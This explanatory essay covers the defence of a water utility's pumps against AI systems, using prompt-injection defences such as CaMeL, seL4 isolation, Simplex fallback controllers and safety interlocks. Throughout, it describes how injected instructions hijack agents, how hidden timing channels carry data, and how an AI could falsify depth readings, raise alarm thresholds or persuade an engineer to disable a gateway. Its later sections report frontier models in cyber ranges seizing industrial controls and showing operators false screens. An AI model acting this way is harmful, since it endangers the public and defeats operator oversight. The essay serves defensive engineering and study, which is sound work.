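| A maintenance closure: one of eight sites, with a start hour and an end hour in the coming week | 18 bits |
| A day's settings for one site, in steps of ten | 83 bits |
| A day's settings for one site, from 0 to 100 | 160 bits |
| A day's settings for all eight sites | 1,278 bits |
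| A 10-kilobyte text field | 80,000 bits |

Security researchers call this approach quantitative information-flow control. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) explains that it measures how much information leaks, rather than only whether a leak occurs.

A "comments" field is a bad idea because, by this calculation, one 10-kilobyte field could carry as much data as 500 days of settings for a site. Sending a 10-kilobyte program through the settings for all eight sites would take about two months and require something on the other side to reassemble it.

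The timing of a message can also carry information. If the sender can choose any second within an hour, that choice can convey up to about 12 bits (log₂3600). The gateway can remove most of this by holding every schedule until a fixed time. Its replies to the sender should also be plain, such as a code for "accepted" or "rejected".

A message with few bits can still be harmful. The schedule with 24 settings of 100 fits easily within 160 bits, and a single setting, which carries less than 7 bits, can overfill a tank that starts at 3.0 metres. Even if a gateway only let the sender choose between two stored schedules, that one bit would be enough to cause harm if one of the schedules were harmful. Allowing only steps of ten nearly halves the capacity but still permits a setting of 100. Limiting the number of bits restricts hidden messages and stray instructions, but the danger of a valid command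 depends on its effect on the tanks, which requires separate physical limits.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

The gateway can accept a maintenance closure as a site and two times, but something first has to extract those values from a contractor's email. A language model can extract them, but the email might contain a prompt injection.

Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on Claude Opus 4.5 in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. It also cites researchers who adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although near-zero attack success had been reported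 for most of the twelve.

A more reliable approach uses two models. The developer Simon Willison proposed this as the "dual LLM" pattern. One model sees only trusted requests and can use tools, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern and also tracks the origin of every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. At the utility, it would go like this:

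1. A clerk asks the assistant to enter the closures from this week's maintenance notices.
2. A planning model sees the clerk's request but not the notices. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the notices, has a site and two times extracted from each, and sends these to the pump model.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It gives each notice to a reading model, which returns the three values.
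4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may see it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a rule written by a programmer examines the labels and allows or refuses the action.

If a notice contains an instruction to mail the schedules to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The reading model might follow the instruction, but it cannot send mail and can only return three values. The notice can still cause a wrong closure time, so the utility should have the clerk keep checking those values against the original.

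### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually measure these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as banking and travel, with 629 attack cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended agent, so it is more expensive to run.

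The loss can be much greater. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 other cases, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, though a stronger planning model might have avoided these failures. In at least 17, the security rules blocked the plan.

The choice of tasks matters even more. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 open-ended tasks that all require this, for example because the agent must log in to a web page first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. Every attack on it also failed, but attacks are easy to block if the system doesn't have to do anything useful. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on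 it succeeded. The researchers had told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so CaMeL might do somewhat better with a person available.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen also need to adapt to what they find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model prepare many branches in advance, and about half go unused in any one run. The larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance. Text on the screen can still influence which branch the agent takes, so each branch must be acceptable on its own.

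Entering maintenance closures takes the same steps every week, so these failures are weak evidence about that job. A programmer could write the plan once and remove the planning model. A fixed program, a typed gateway and a reading model without tools would then do the work. The utility can't foresee the steps in the assistant's general office work, so it would lose more by applying CaMeL there.

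### When agents call other agents

Protecting each agent in a group doesn't necessarily protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a central agent delegates work to others. The central agent may correctly label text as untrusted and then include it in a request to another agent, which doesn't receive the label and trusts everything in the request.

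Peters-Gill and colleagues propose splitting each request in two. Trusted instructions go through one channel, and untrusted values go through another with their labels attached. Only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the split requests. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but they also argue mathematically that giving each agent its own CaMeL leaves a gap in almost any such group that reads untrusted data. Agents completed fewer tasks with split requests, although the loss was small for the strongest models.

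If the utility's assistant calls the pump model through another agent, that agent needs the same two channels. Letting the assistant call the gateway directly would be simpler.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which restricts how data may move through a system. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality rules, which keep sensitive data away from people who shouldn't see it, from integrity rules, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs. The pumps mainly need integrity rules, since tank levels are not very sensitive.

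A value that a program calculates from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. If the demand forecast combines meter readings with a figure from a stranger's mail, the whole forecast counts as coming from the stranger. A system can also apply this rule to the agent itself. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent starts with permission to read an inbox and to fetch web pages, and loses the second permission as soon as it reads an untrusted message:

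tools afterwards = tools before − tools that untrusted text revokes.

This is simple to enforce but crude, because an agent that reads one harmless newsletter loses its tools as well.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use the permissions that an organisation has already given to its people. Their system records everyone whose information influenced an action a and allows the action only if each of them may perform it:

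allow a if P(u, a) holds for every person u who influenced a.

The record of influences must also be complete and name at least one person. Suppose an operator at the utility may enter closures and start the pump model, while a contractor may only enter closures. After the assistant reads the contractor's mail, it can enter a closure for the operator but can't start the model, so it doesn't have to decide whether the mail is malicious.

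Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue for keeping this check outside the language model. If a person with permission and an attacker send identical messages, a defence that examines only the text must treat them alike, so it either admits the attacker's request or refuses the legitimate one. They prove that their rule prevents people from gaining authority through the agent, provided that the system records every influence correctly. They make no claim about how many useful tasks the rule would block.

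Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report better results for usefulness in *PACE*. PACE checks the sources of the data and the user's authority immediately before each tool runs. Across eight benchmarks, agents with PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than undefended agents. But the researchers tested a looser version than the one their proofs cover. The tested version can restore an action after one of its checks has proposed blocking it, so the proven guarantee does not apply to it.

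Most of these rules apply to one action at a time. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks a whole plan before any of it runs. The utility could require the depth check to come before any step that sends a schedule to the operator. The researchers tested CaMeLoT on seven unsafe plans they had designed to need this kind of check. It caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one.

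All of these methods depend on correct labels at the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that a stranger's text looks trusted when a clerk pastes it into a request. They add that checks on an agent's actions do not stop it from giving misleading text to a person. For example, a malicious notice could lead the assistant to write a false summary, and the operator could then make the wrong decision even if every label was correct.

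There is also little evidence on how well these defences work against attackers who have studied them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. This was a small test of one weak model by a company that builds such defences, and the adapted attack may have been poor.

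### A helicopter with an untrusted camera

The strongest field evidence for separation comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to protect vehicles from cyberattack. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A flight computer controlled its motors and sensors, while a mission computer handled the camera and communication with the ground.

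*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by researchers who did the work, reports that in 2013 a team of professional attackers took over the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. The engineers then divided the mission computer's software into isolated parts. In February 2017, the attackers tried again during a flight. This time they had all the code and documentation, and the engineers gave them full control of the part that ran the camera. They disrupted some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter. DARPA (2025) writes that two test pilots were on board.

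The isolation came from seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. seL4 lets one program affect another only if the first holds a capability for doing so.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on existing software, and their sequence of steps would also suit other organisations. They first moved the whole mission program into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. Next, they split it into several virtual machines with only the necessary connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts as small programs that didn't need a full operating system, and left the camera in a virtual machine that they assumed an attacker could take over.

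Only some of the claims about the result have a mathematical proof behind them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The kernel's code does what its specification says | Proof that a computer has checked |
| No program gains authority or changes data beyond what the access policy allows | Proof that a computer has checked |
| No program learns about another without permission | Proof that a computer has checked, but it leaves out timing |
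| The start-up program sets the permissions correctly | Proof about a model of that program, not its actual code |
| The hardware behaves as the proofs describe | Assumption |
| The network software works properly | Careful programming and established code |
| A captured camera can't affect safe flight | Informal argument from the other claims, and the flight test |

For a smaller research aircraft with the same design, the engineers also assumed strong encryption and left radio jamming out of account.

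Isolation prevented the attackers from giving flight commands directly, but the captured camera could still send false pictures or positions to the program that managed the mission. That program checked the camera's data before using it, because data in the proper format can still be false. A pump schedule similarly needs a check on its effects as well as its format.

The test is impressive because the attackers started inside the machine, as a general AI system at the utility would. But it involved only one aircraft and human attackers with limited time, and the people reporting it had built or paid for the defences. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack on drones that the HACMS approach would not protect against by itself. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since used the same kernel, seL4, to contain autonomous software. Running in a virtual machine on seL4,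 its unmodified program for coordinating several drones completed a simulated surveillance mission.

### Control of updates

If the supplier uses a coding agent, the agent's work can cross every boundary in the utility's network as part of an update. The utility therefore needs to know how the supplier reviews that work and what happens to an update on its way to the pumps.

Someone other than the author should review each change, without relying only on the AI system that wrote it. Even careful review has limits. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, describe an add-on for sending mail whose code is the same in a safe and an unsafe version. Only the written instructions to the language model differ, and they determine what goes into the mail. Reviewers of a product that contains a language model must therefore read its prompts and settings as well as its code. They may still be unable to predict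 what the model will do with them, so the checks on actions as they run must stay in place.

After the review, the supplier adds a digital signature to the update. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. It shows who approved the update and that nobody has changed it since, but an approved update can still be harmful. No general system should have access to the signing key, and the key should not be on a computer where a coding agent runs.

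At the utility, an engineer could handle an update in this order:

1. Download it on an office computer and carry it to a test computer that has no connection to the pumps.
2. Check the signature and make sure that the version number is higher than the current one. An old version with a known flaw would also have a valid signature.
3. Give the new model last year's figures and compare its 70,080 settings with those of the current version. Somebody should be able to explain any large difference.
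4. Install it on the pump model's computer and keep the previous version, so that the operators can return to it within minutes.

The utility should also fix the exact version of any model it uses. For a model that runs on its own computer, the utility can record a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file, and have a small program recalculate the hash and compare it with the record before each run. The hash will almost certainly change if even one parameter does. The utility can't check a model on the supplier's servers this way and has to rely on the contract. That is a good reason to run the pump model locally, especially as a program that produces 192 numbers a day doesn't need a large data centre.

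These precautions also delay security fixes. An isolated computer can usually wait longer for a fix than one on the internet, but the utility should have a faster procedure for fixing urgent flaws in the gateway.

### Channels that nobody has modelled

One objection is that these designs protect only the channels their designers thought of, and a system much more capable than those designers would find others. The research gives this objection some support. The seL4 proofs don't cover timing, so a program might learn something about another by measuring how long its own work takes. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers found two ways information could leak through their system. No one has yet tested a separated system like the Little Bird against an AI far more capable than human attackers.

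Defenders of separation reply that fewer and simpler channels are easier to check. The six components on the utility's map could have 30 one-way connections (6 × 5). If the design keeps only a few, an engineer can examine each one closely. A gateway that reads 24 numbers needs perhaps a few hundred lines of code, and a specialist might prove it correct. Nobody can prove that an office assistant or the mail system it uses is correct. Engineers can also remove hardware that a hidden channel might use, such as a wireless card or a shared disk.

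The reply is stronger for control than for secrecy. A hidden channel leaks a secret if anyone outside can detect the signal, but a general system can use one to control the pump model only if something on the other side also responds to the signal. A pump model that reads only typed numbers won't react to small variations in a message's timing, whereas a second language model might. Keeping the tool narrow therefore makes the separation more effective.

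That argument doesn't cover flaws in the gateway's code or in the computer it runs on, which might let an unusual message do more than the designer intended. It also doesn't cover the people who can open a connection. If an assistant convinces an engineer that the gateway is faulty, the engineer may switch it off for an afternoon, so the utility should require a second person to approve any change to the gateway.

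## Keeping physical plant safe whatever the AI commands

The water utility's gateway lets through any schedule of 24 settings from 0 to 100, including one with every setting at 100. An operator might approve that schedule by mistake, or a general system might find a way around the gateway. The utility therefore needs equipment close to the pumps that prevents an overflow even if the AI, or whoever controls it, sends the worst possible commands. Control engineers have built such equipment for decades, mainly to guard against faults and human error.

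### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels by how close it is to the physical process. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use this model to show where AI is or might be used. The last column of the table applies the model to the utility.

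| Level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI | At the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Supply data for training models | Depth sensors, pumps, inlet valves |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that run one process | Small trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads | Pump controllers |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control software | Early warning of equipment faults | Operator's console |
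| 3: site-wide supervision | Records of past readings, production planning | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | Pump model |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Mail, accounts, office software | Language models and agents | Office assistant |

Narrow predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. At the utility, levels 0 to 2 form the pump network. A general system that started in the office would have to cross two boundaries to reach a pump, between levels 4 and 3 and between levels 3 and 2.

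A single cable can bypass the plant arrangement the model recommends. Some suppliers now build AI into field devices that need an internet connection to work. Such a device would connect level 0 directly to the supplier's servers, skipping the levels in between. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run without that connection and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

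AI is also moving down the levels. Robert M. Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that manufacturers and grid operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output directly changes the process. Some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee's company sells monitoring for such plants, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but he is well placed to see what its customers install.

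### What CISA and its partners advise

The agencies' December 2025 advice covers all kinds of machine learning, including language models, so it applies to both the pump model and the office assistant. Following it is voluntary. Four of its recommendations matter most here.

The agencies prefer that the plant network push out the readings an AI system needs, rather than have the AI log in to fetch them. An AI system with a standing connection into the plant gives attackers a permanent route in. The utility's data diode meets this recommendation for tank levels, but not for the schedules, which have to go into the plant.

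The agencies also want owners to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop. They distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence the process directly and can make a problem worse before an operator notices. For active systems, they suggest adding points where a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor prompts a person to step in.

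Every process that uses AI needs a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the plant reverts. This only works if somebody can still run the plant, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Lee adds that an AI supplier might go out of business overnight, which is a commercial reason to keep those skills. The utility could run its pumps on the conventional rule for one day a month to exercise both the equipment and the operators, though its electricity would cost slightly more.

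Finally, the agencies judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, where safety means physical safety rather than data security. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a language model can produce plausible but false information. This is a judgement about current systems, and they cite no experiment to support it. It doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise alarms for an engineer, but a false summary could still lead the engineer to make an unsafe decision, so the utility should display the original readings next to any summary.

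Narrow models can also cause a more ordinary problem, false alarms. Suppose a model checks the pumps at each of the eight sites once a day and wrongly reports a fault 1% of the time. That makes 8 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 29 false alarms a year. If it also catches two real faults, only about one alarm in 16 is genuine, and operators may start to ignore them. The agencies therefore ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a 99% accuracy rate is misleading on its own.

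### A fallback controller and a switch

The agencies don't specify when a plant should revert to its conventional controls, but if it waits until the tank is overflowing, the fallback comes too late. The Simplex architecture gives a precise answer. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

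A Simplex system has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the plant. A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the plant safe, though it may waste energy or work slowly. A switch measures the state of the plant at regular intervals and hands control to the fallback before the plant reaches a state in which the fallback could no longer prevent harm.

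Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switch. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) explains that this lets them use an untrusted controller safely without verifying or certifying it. The guarantee holds whatever the reason the controller misbehaves, whether the pump model was badly trained, received a faulty update or was taken over by a general system. It also covers absorption, because the switch treats a schedule from the office assistant the same way as one from the pump model.

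The safety envelope that the switch enforces follows from a condition that engineers can write down exactly. Let S be the set of safe states, such as all depths between 1.0 and 4.5 metres. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe:

R = {x : if the fallback takes over at x, the plant stays in S from then on}.

R is smaller than S. A tank at 4.49 metres that is filling quickly is still safe, but it is too late to save it. If the switch checks the plant every Δ seconds, it may leave the AI in control at state x only if

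Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R,

where Reach(x, Δ) is the set of all states that the plant could enter within the next Δ seconds under any command the AI might give.

To prove that this works, suppose the plant starts in R. If the condition holds at a check, the plant will still be in R at the next one, whatever the AI does in between. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over while the plant is in R and, by the definition of R, keeps it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check.

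The hard part is calculating the two sets. A tank has one important quantity, its depth, and engineers know how fast it can change. A chemical reactor has many interacting temperatures, pressures and flows, so its engineers may have to use a rough, cautious estimate of R. The more cautious the estimate, the more often the fallback takes over unnecessarily. Mehmood et al. (2021) describe a variant in which the fallback looks ahead and supplies a sequence of commands instead of a single command, so the switch can check a whole recovery plan.

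### The switching depth for a tank

Each tank at the utility fills through an inlet valve that takes 300 seconds to close, because closing it faster would send a damaging pressure surge through the pipe. A small computer at the tank reads the depth every 60 seconds. At the maximum net inflow of 0.25 cubic metres a second, the water rises 0.0005 metres a second.

While the valve closes, the depth can increase by at most

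0.0005 × 300 = 0.15 metres.

The fallback can therefore prevent an overflow from any depth up to 4.5 − 0.15 = 4.35 metres, which is the upper edge of R. Before the next check, the water can rise another

0.0005 × 60 = 0.03 metres.

The switch must act if it measures the water at 4.35 − 0.03 = 4.32 metres or higher. The water can rise 0.0005 × 360 = 0.18 metres during the two delays combined.

In the worst case, the switch reads 4.319 metres and leaves the AI in control, and the AI keeps the pumps at full power. A minute later the depth is 4.349 metres, so the fallback takes over and begins to close the valve. Even if the full flow continued until the valve had shut, the water would stop at 4.499 metres. But the flow falls as the valve closes, so the level would probably peak nearer 4.42 metres.

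The utility gives up little for this protection. The AI can still use the range from 1.0 to 4.32 metres, which is about 95% of the permitted range. Slower checks would make it much more expensive:

| Time between checks | Possible rise before the valve is shut | Switching depth | Share of the range left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.18 metres | 4.32 metres | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 0.45 metres | 4.05 metres | 87% |
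| 1 hour | 1.95 metres | 2.55 metres | 44% |

The last row shows why the utility can't rely on checking the depth only when each hourly pump setting begins. The switch would then have to act at 2.55 metres, leaving the AI less than half of the permitted range.

After taking over, the fallback follows the earlier rule, which stops pumping at 4 metres and starts again at 2. The utility also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If that happened as soon as the depth fell below 4.32 metres, a faulty model could fill the tank to the limit again within minutes and wear out the valve. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control. The utility could also leave the fallback in control until an operator has found out what went wrong.

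The lower limit needs its own switching depth, based on the fastest rate at which customers can empty the tank and how long the pumps take to start. A fallback can't fix a broken pump or meet a demand greater than the pumps can supply. R therefore depends on the condition of the equipment, and the engineers must recalculate it if, for example, an ageing valve starts to take 400 seconds to close. The switching depth would then be 4.27 metres.

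### DeepMind's control of data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system, a well-known case of a narrow AI directly controlling industrial equipment, combined several of these ideas. In 2016, Google and its sister AI company, DeepMind, used neural networks to recommend cooling settings, and people carried out the recommendations. In 2018, DeepMind announced that a newer version was setting the cooling equipment itself.

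Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination that used the least energy within safety constraints. It sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of constraints before acting on it. The AI system discarded actions whose outcome it was unsure about. The plant went back to its conventional rules automatically if something failed, and operators could end AI control at any time with the same result.

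DeepMind reported that, after several months, the system was saving an average of about 30% of the energy used for cooling, which is only part of a data centre's electricity use. DeepMind had confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

In 2022, researchers from DeepMind and Google reported live trials of a related system in two commercial buildings, where it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. These lower figures suggest that a plant owner shouldn't expect 30%. They don't show that the method had become worse, because the buildings and the controls it replaced were different.

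The local check is the part most worth copying. A conventional controller enforced its own constraints, so the data centre's operators did not have to trust the remote AI to stay within limits. DeepMind described these as engineering safeguards and did not present a Simplex proof that the fallback could recover from every state the AI was allowed to reach. A mistake would probably also have done less harm than at a chemical plant, where an hour of wrong commands can injure people.

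### When the AI can change the reading or the limit

The calculation for the tank assumes that the switch knows the true depth and that its threshold stays at 4.32 metres. Suppose the sensor reads too low by e metres and the threshold is θ. The water can then reach a depth of

θ + e + 0.18 metres,

which is within the limit only if θ + e is at most 4.32.

If the AI can subtract 0.3 metres from every reading, the switch acts only at a true depth of about 4.62 metres, when the tank has already exceeded its limit, and the water could keep rising to 4.80 metres. If the AI can instead raise the threshold to 4.6 metres, the water can reach 4.78 metres. A reading frozen at 3.0 metres is worse, because the switch never acts and the tank passes its limit after 50 minutes. In each case the switch and the fallback work as designed and the proof is still correct, but the proof's assumptions no longer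 hold.

This can happen without the AI intending it. Suppose the operators complain about too many alarms and somebody asks the office assistant to reduce the number. An assistant with access to the settings could raise the threshold by 10 centimetres, which would stop most of the alarms but let the level in the tank reach 4.60 metres.

Attackers can already change settings of this kind at many plants. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), a group that US agencies have tracked and believe is linked to Iran has been attacking industrial controllers in American water and energy systems since at least March 2026. The group uses the manufacturer's own configuration software, so it doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. A limit stored in an ordinary pump controller would offer little protection, because such an attacker could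 rewrite both the limit and the pump commands in one session.

The switch should therefore run on its own small computer, with its own depth sensor and no connection that lets anyone change the threshold remotely. An engineer would have to go to the tank to change it. The computer can still send its readings to the operators through the data diode.

It can also check whether a reading is physically possible. The depth can't rise by more than 0.03 metres in a minute, so a larger jump means the sensor is faulty or someone has tampered with it. A constant reading is suspicious if a separate flow meter shows much more water entering than leaving. These checks don't catch a false reading that drifts slowly and plausibly, so a sensor of a different type is also useful.

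Timing is another weak point if the AI and the switch share a computer. The AI could keep the processor so busy that the check runs every ten minutes instead of every minute, and the water could then reach 4.32 + 0.45 = 4.77 metres. For systems controlled by neural networks, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses this problem with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts. The hypervisor reserves memory capacity for each part and guarantees a maximum delay for messages between them. A drone or a car may need this arrangement because it has little room for extra computers, but a water tank has room for a second computer, which is easier to trust than a shared one.

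### Safety instrumented systems

Plants that handle dangerous materials usually have another layer of protection, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, a controller that detects when a limit has been crossed, and its own means of acting, such as a valve or a power cut-off. It normally does nothing, but when a limit is crossed, it puts the plant into a safe state, usually by shutting it down.

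A Simplex fallback keeps the process running less efficiently, whereas a safety instrumented system stops it. The two complement each other, and the utility could use a very simple version of the second. A float at 4.45 metres would lift a mechanical switch that cuts the power to the pumps. If the inlet valve stuck open, the water would rise past 4.42 metres and reach the float. Assuming the flow stops within 20 seconds of the power cut, the water would stop rising at 4.46 metres. A sudden stop may cause a pressure surge in the pipes, but the utility can accept that in an emergency to avoid an overflow.

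Engineers grade such systems by how often they fail when needed. Under the international standards, a system at safety integrity level 1 fails between one in ten and one in a hundred times that it is needed. A system at level 2 fails between one in a hundred and one in a thousand times.

These figures make it attractive to combine layers, but only if the layers are independent. Suppose the depth switch and the float cut-off each fail once in a hundred cases of need, for unrelated reasons. Both then fail together in

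0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one case in 10,000. Now suppose that, to save money, the utility connects both to one depth sensor, which fails once in 200 cases. The chance that neither works becomes roughly

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051,

or about one case in 200. The shared sensor makes an overflow about fifty times as likely.

Even the better figure covers only accidental failures. Random faults rarely strike both layers at once, but an attacker, or a general AI system pursuing a goal that the protection obstructs, can disable one and then the other. Multiplying the layers' failure rates does not give the probability of that. Protection against deliberate interference depends on whether anything that can command the pumps can also reach the float switch. No software can reach a mechanical switch that has no network connection.

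### The Triton attack

A safety system that is separate in function can still be compromised if it is reachable over a network. In 2017, attackers targeted a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia that used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. They gained access to an engineering workstation that could program the controllers and used it to install their own code, which researchers named Triton.

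The plant avoided a disaster partly because the attackers made a mistake. While they were tampering with the safety controllers, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down the process, as they were designed to do. An investigation into the shutdown found the malware. The security company FireEye made the case public in December 2017. In 2020, the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute over its connection to the malware.

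Nobody has suggested that AI played any part in the attack. It matters here because someone with access to the right workstation could reprogram the safety controllers, even though they were separate devices with a separate job and would have looked independent on a diagram of the plant. An attacker who controls both the process and its safety system can push the process into a dangerous state and prevent the shutdown that should follow.

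The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but investigators found that it had been left in the position that allowed changes. Leaving it there is convenient because an engineer can make changes from a desk instead of walking to the cabinet. The attack would have been much harder if the key had been in the "run" position.

The utility can apply this case in two ways. Any programmable safety device should have a physical lock against changes and an alarm that sounds when somebody opens the lock. An engineer should also trace who can reprogram each protective device, as with the pump model, and include every safety controller on the utility's map, even one that hasn't acted for ten years.

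### What the envelope leaves out

A safety envelope limits only the quantities that engineers include in it. The depth limits would not prevent an AI from switching a pump on and off every few minutes, which wears out the motor, or from pumping only when electricity is most expensive.

The AI could also keep every tank at 1.05 metres, which is within the limits. Each tank would then hold only 0.05 × 500 = 25 cubic metres of water above the lower limit. If the pumps failed while customers were drawing 0.2 cubic metres a second from a tank, its water would fall to that limit in about two minutes, compared with about 83 minutes if it had started at 3.0 metres. If the utility wants a reserve for power cuts and fires, it has to add one to the envelope as a separate limit.

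Interactions between sites are harder to guard against. A switch at one tank receives no information about the other seven. Eight schedules that are safe individually might start all the pumps in the same second and overload the power supply. Another simple device could prevent this, such as a timer that lets only one site start its pumps in any given minute. Each device is cheap, but somebody has to think of the danger first, and a general system looking for gaps might find one that the engineers had missed.

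The envelope therefore protects best against the few outcomes that would do lasting damage, such as overflow, excess pressure or a dry tank. Operator approval and limits on the pump model's inputs are still needed to guard against schedules that are bad but would not cause such damage.

### Tests of general AI against industrial systems

How much protection a plant needs also depends on what a general system could do if it tried to break in. Researchers study this in cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of AISI's ranges, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

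Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range when AISI first reported on the model in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the office part of the simulated network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

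These ranges are easier to attack than a real plant. The model starts with access to an undefended network and is not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real operator might notice the intrusion at the second step. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, whose results appeared at the start of December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over this simulated company network in every run they completed, although AISI had planted no route for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

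Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers but no security staff or industrial equipment. The developers' safeguards were off, and a router configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zero Energy is relevant to the utility because the office network is the first obstacle between the assistant and the pumps, and Mythos Preview had got stuck at that stage in April. The utility should no longer assume that a well-protected office network will stop a capable model that is trying to get through.

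The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in a laboratory with hundreds of industrial devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone. The models had to wait for a person's consent before taking any physical action.

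In these tests, one model found that a single gateway had open connections to fourteen devices in both parts of the plant, so the division between those parts did not contain the model. It also recognised that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show false information. A local setting on the equipment did block a remote motor start in one run, and one controller at first refused a command to stop. But the models often found another way, so these settings mostly delayed them rather than stopping them.

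Booz Allen sells security services, and meeting each objective doesn't show how reliably a model could do it again. But the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary means of communication, which suggests that many real plants have the same weaknesses. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* similarly reports that the AI models used in the attack on the Mexican water utility invented no new methods for attacking industrial systems but greatly sped up the use of known ones.

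The security company Frenos published a larger study in October 2026, which measured planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos tested ten models without naming them. According to Yeni Şafak, the 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs.

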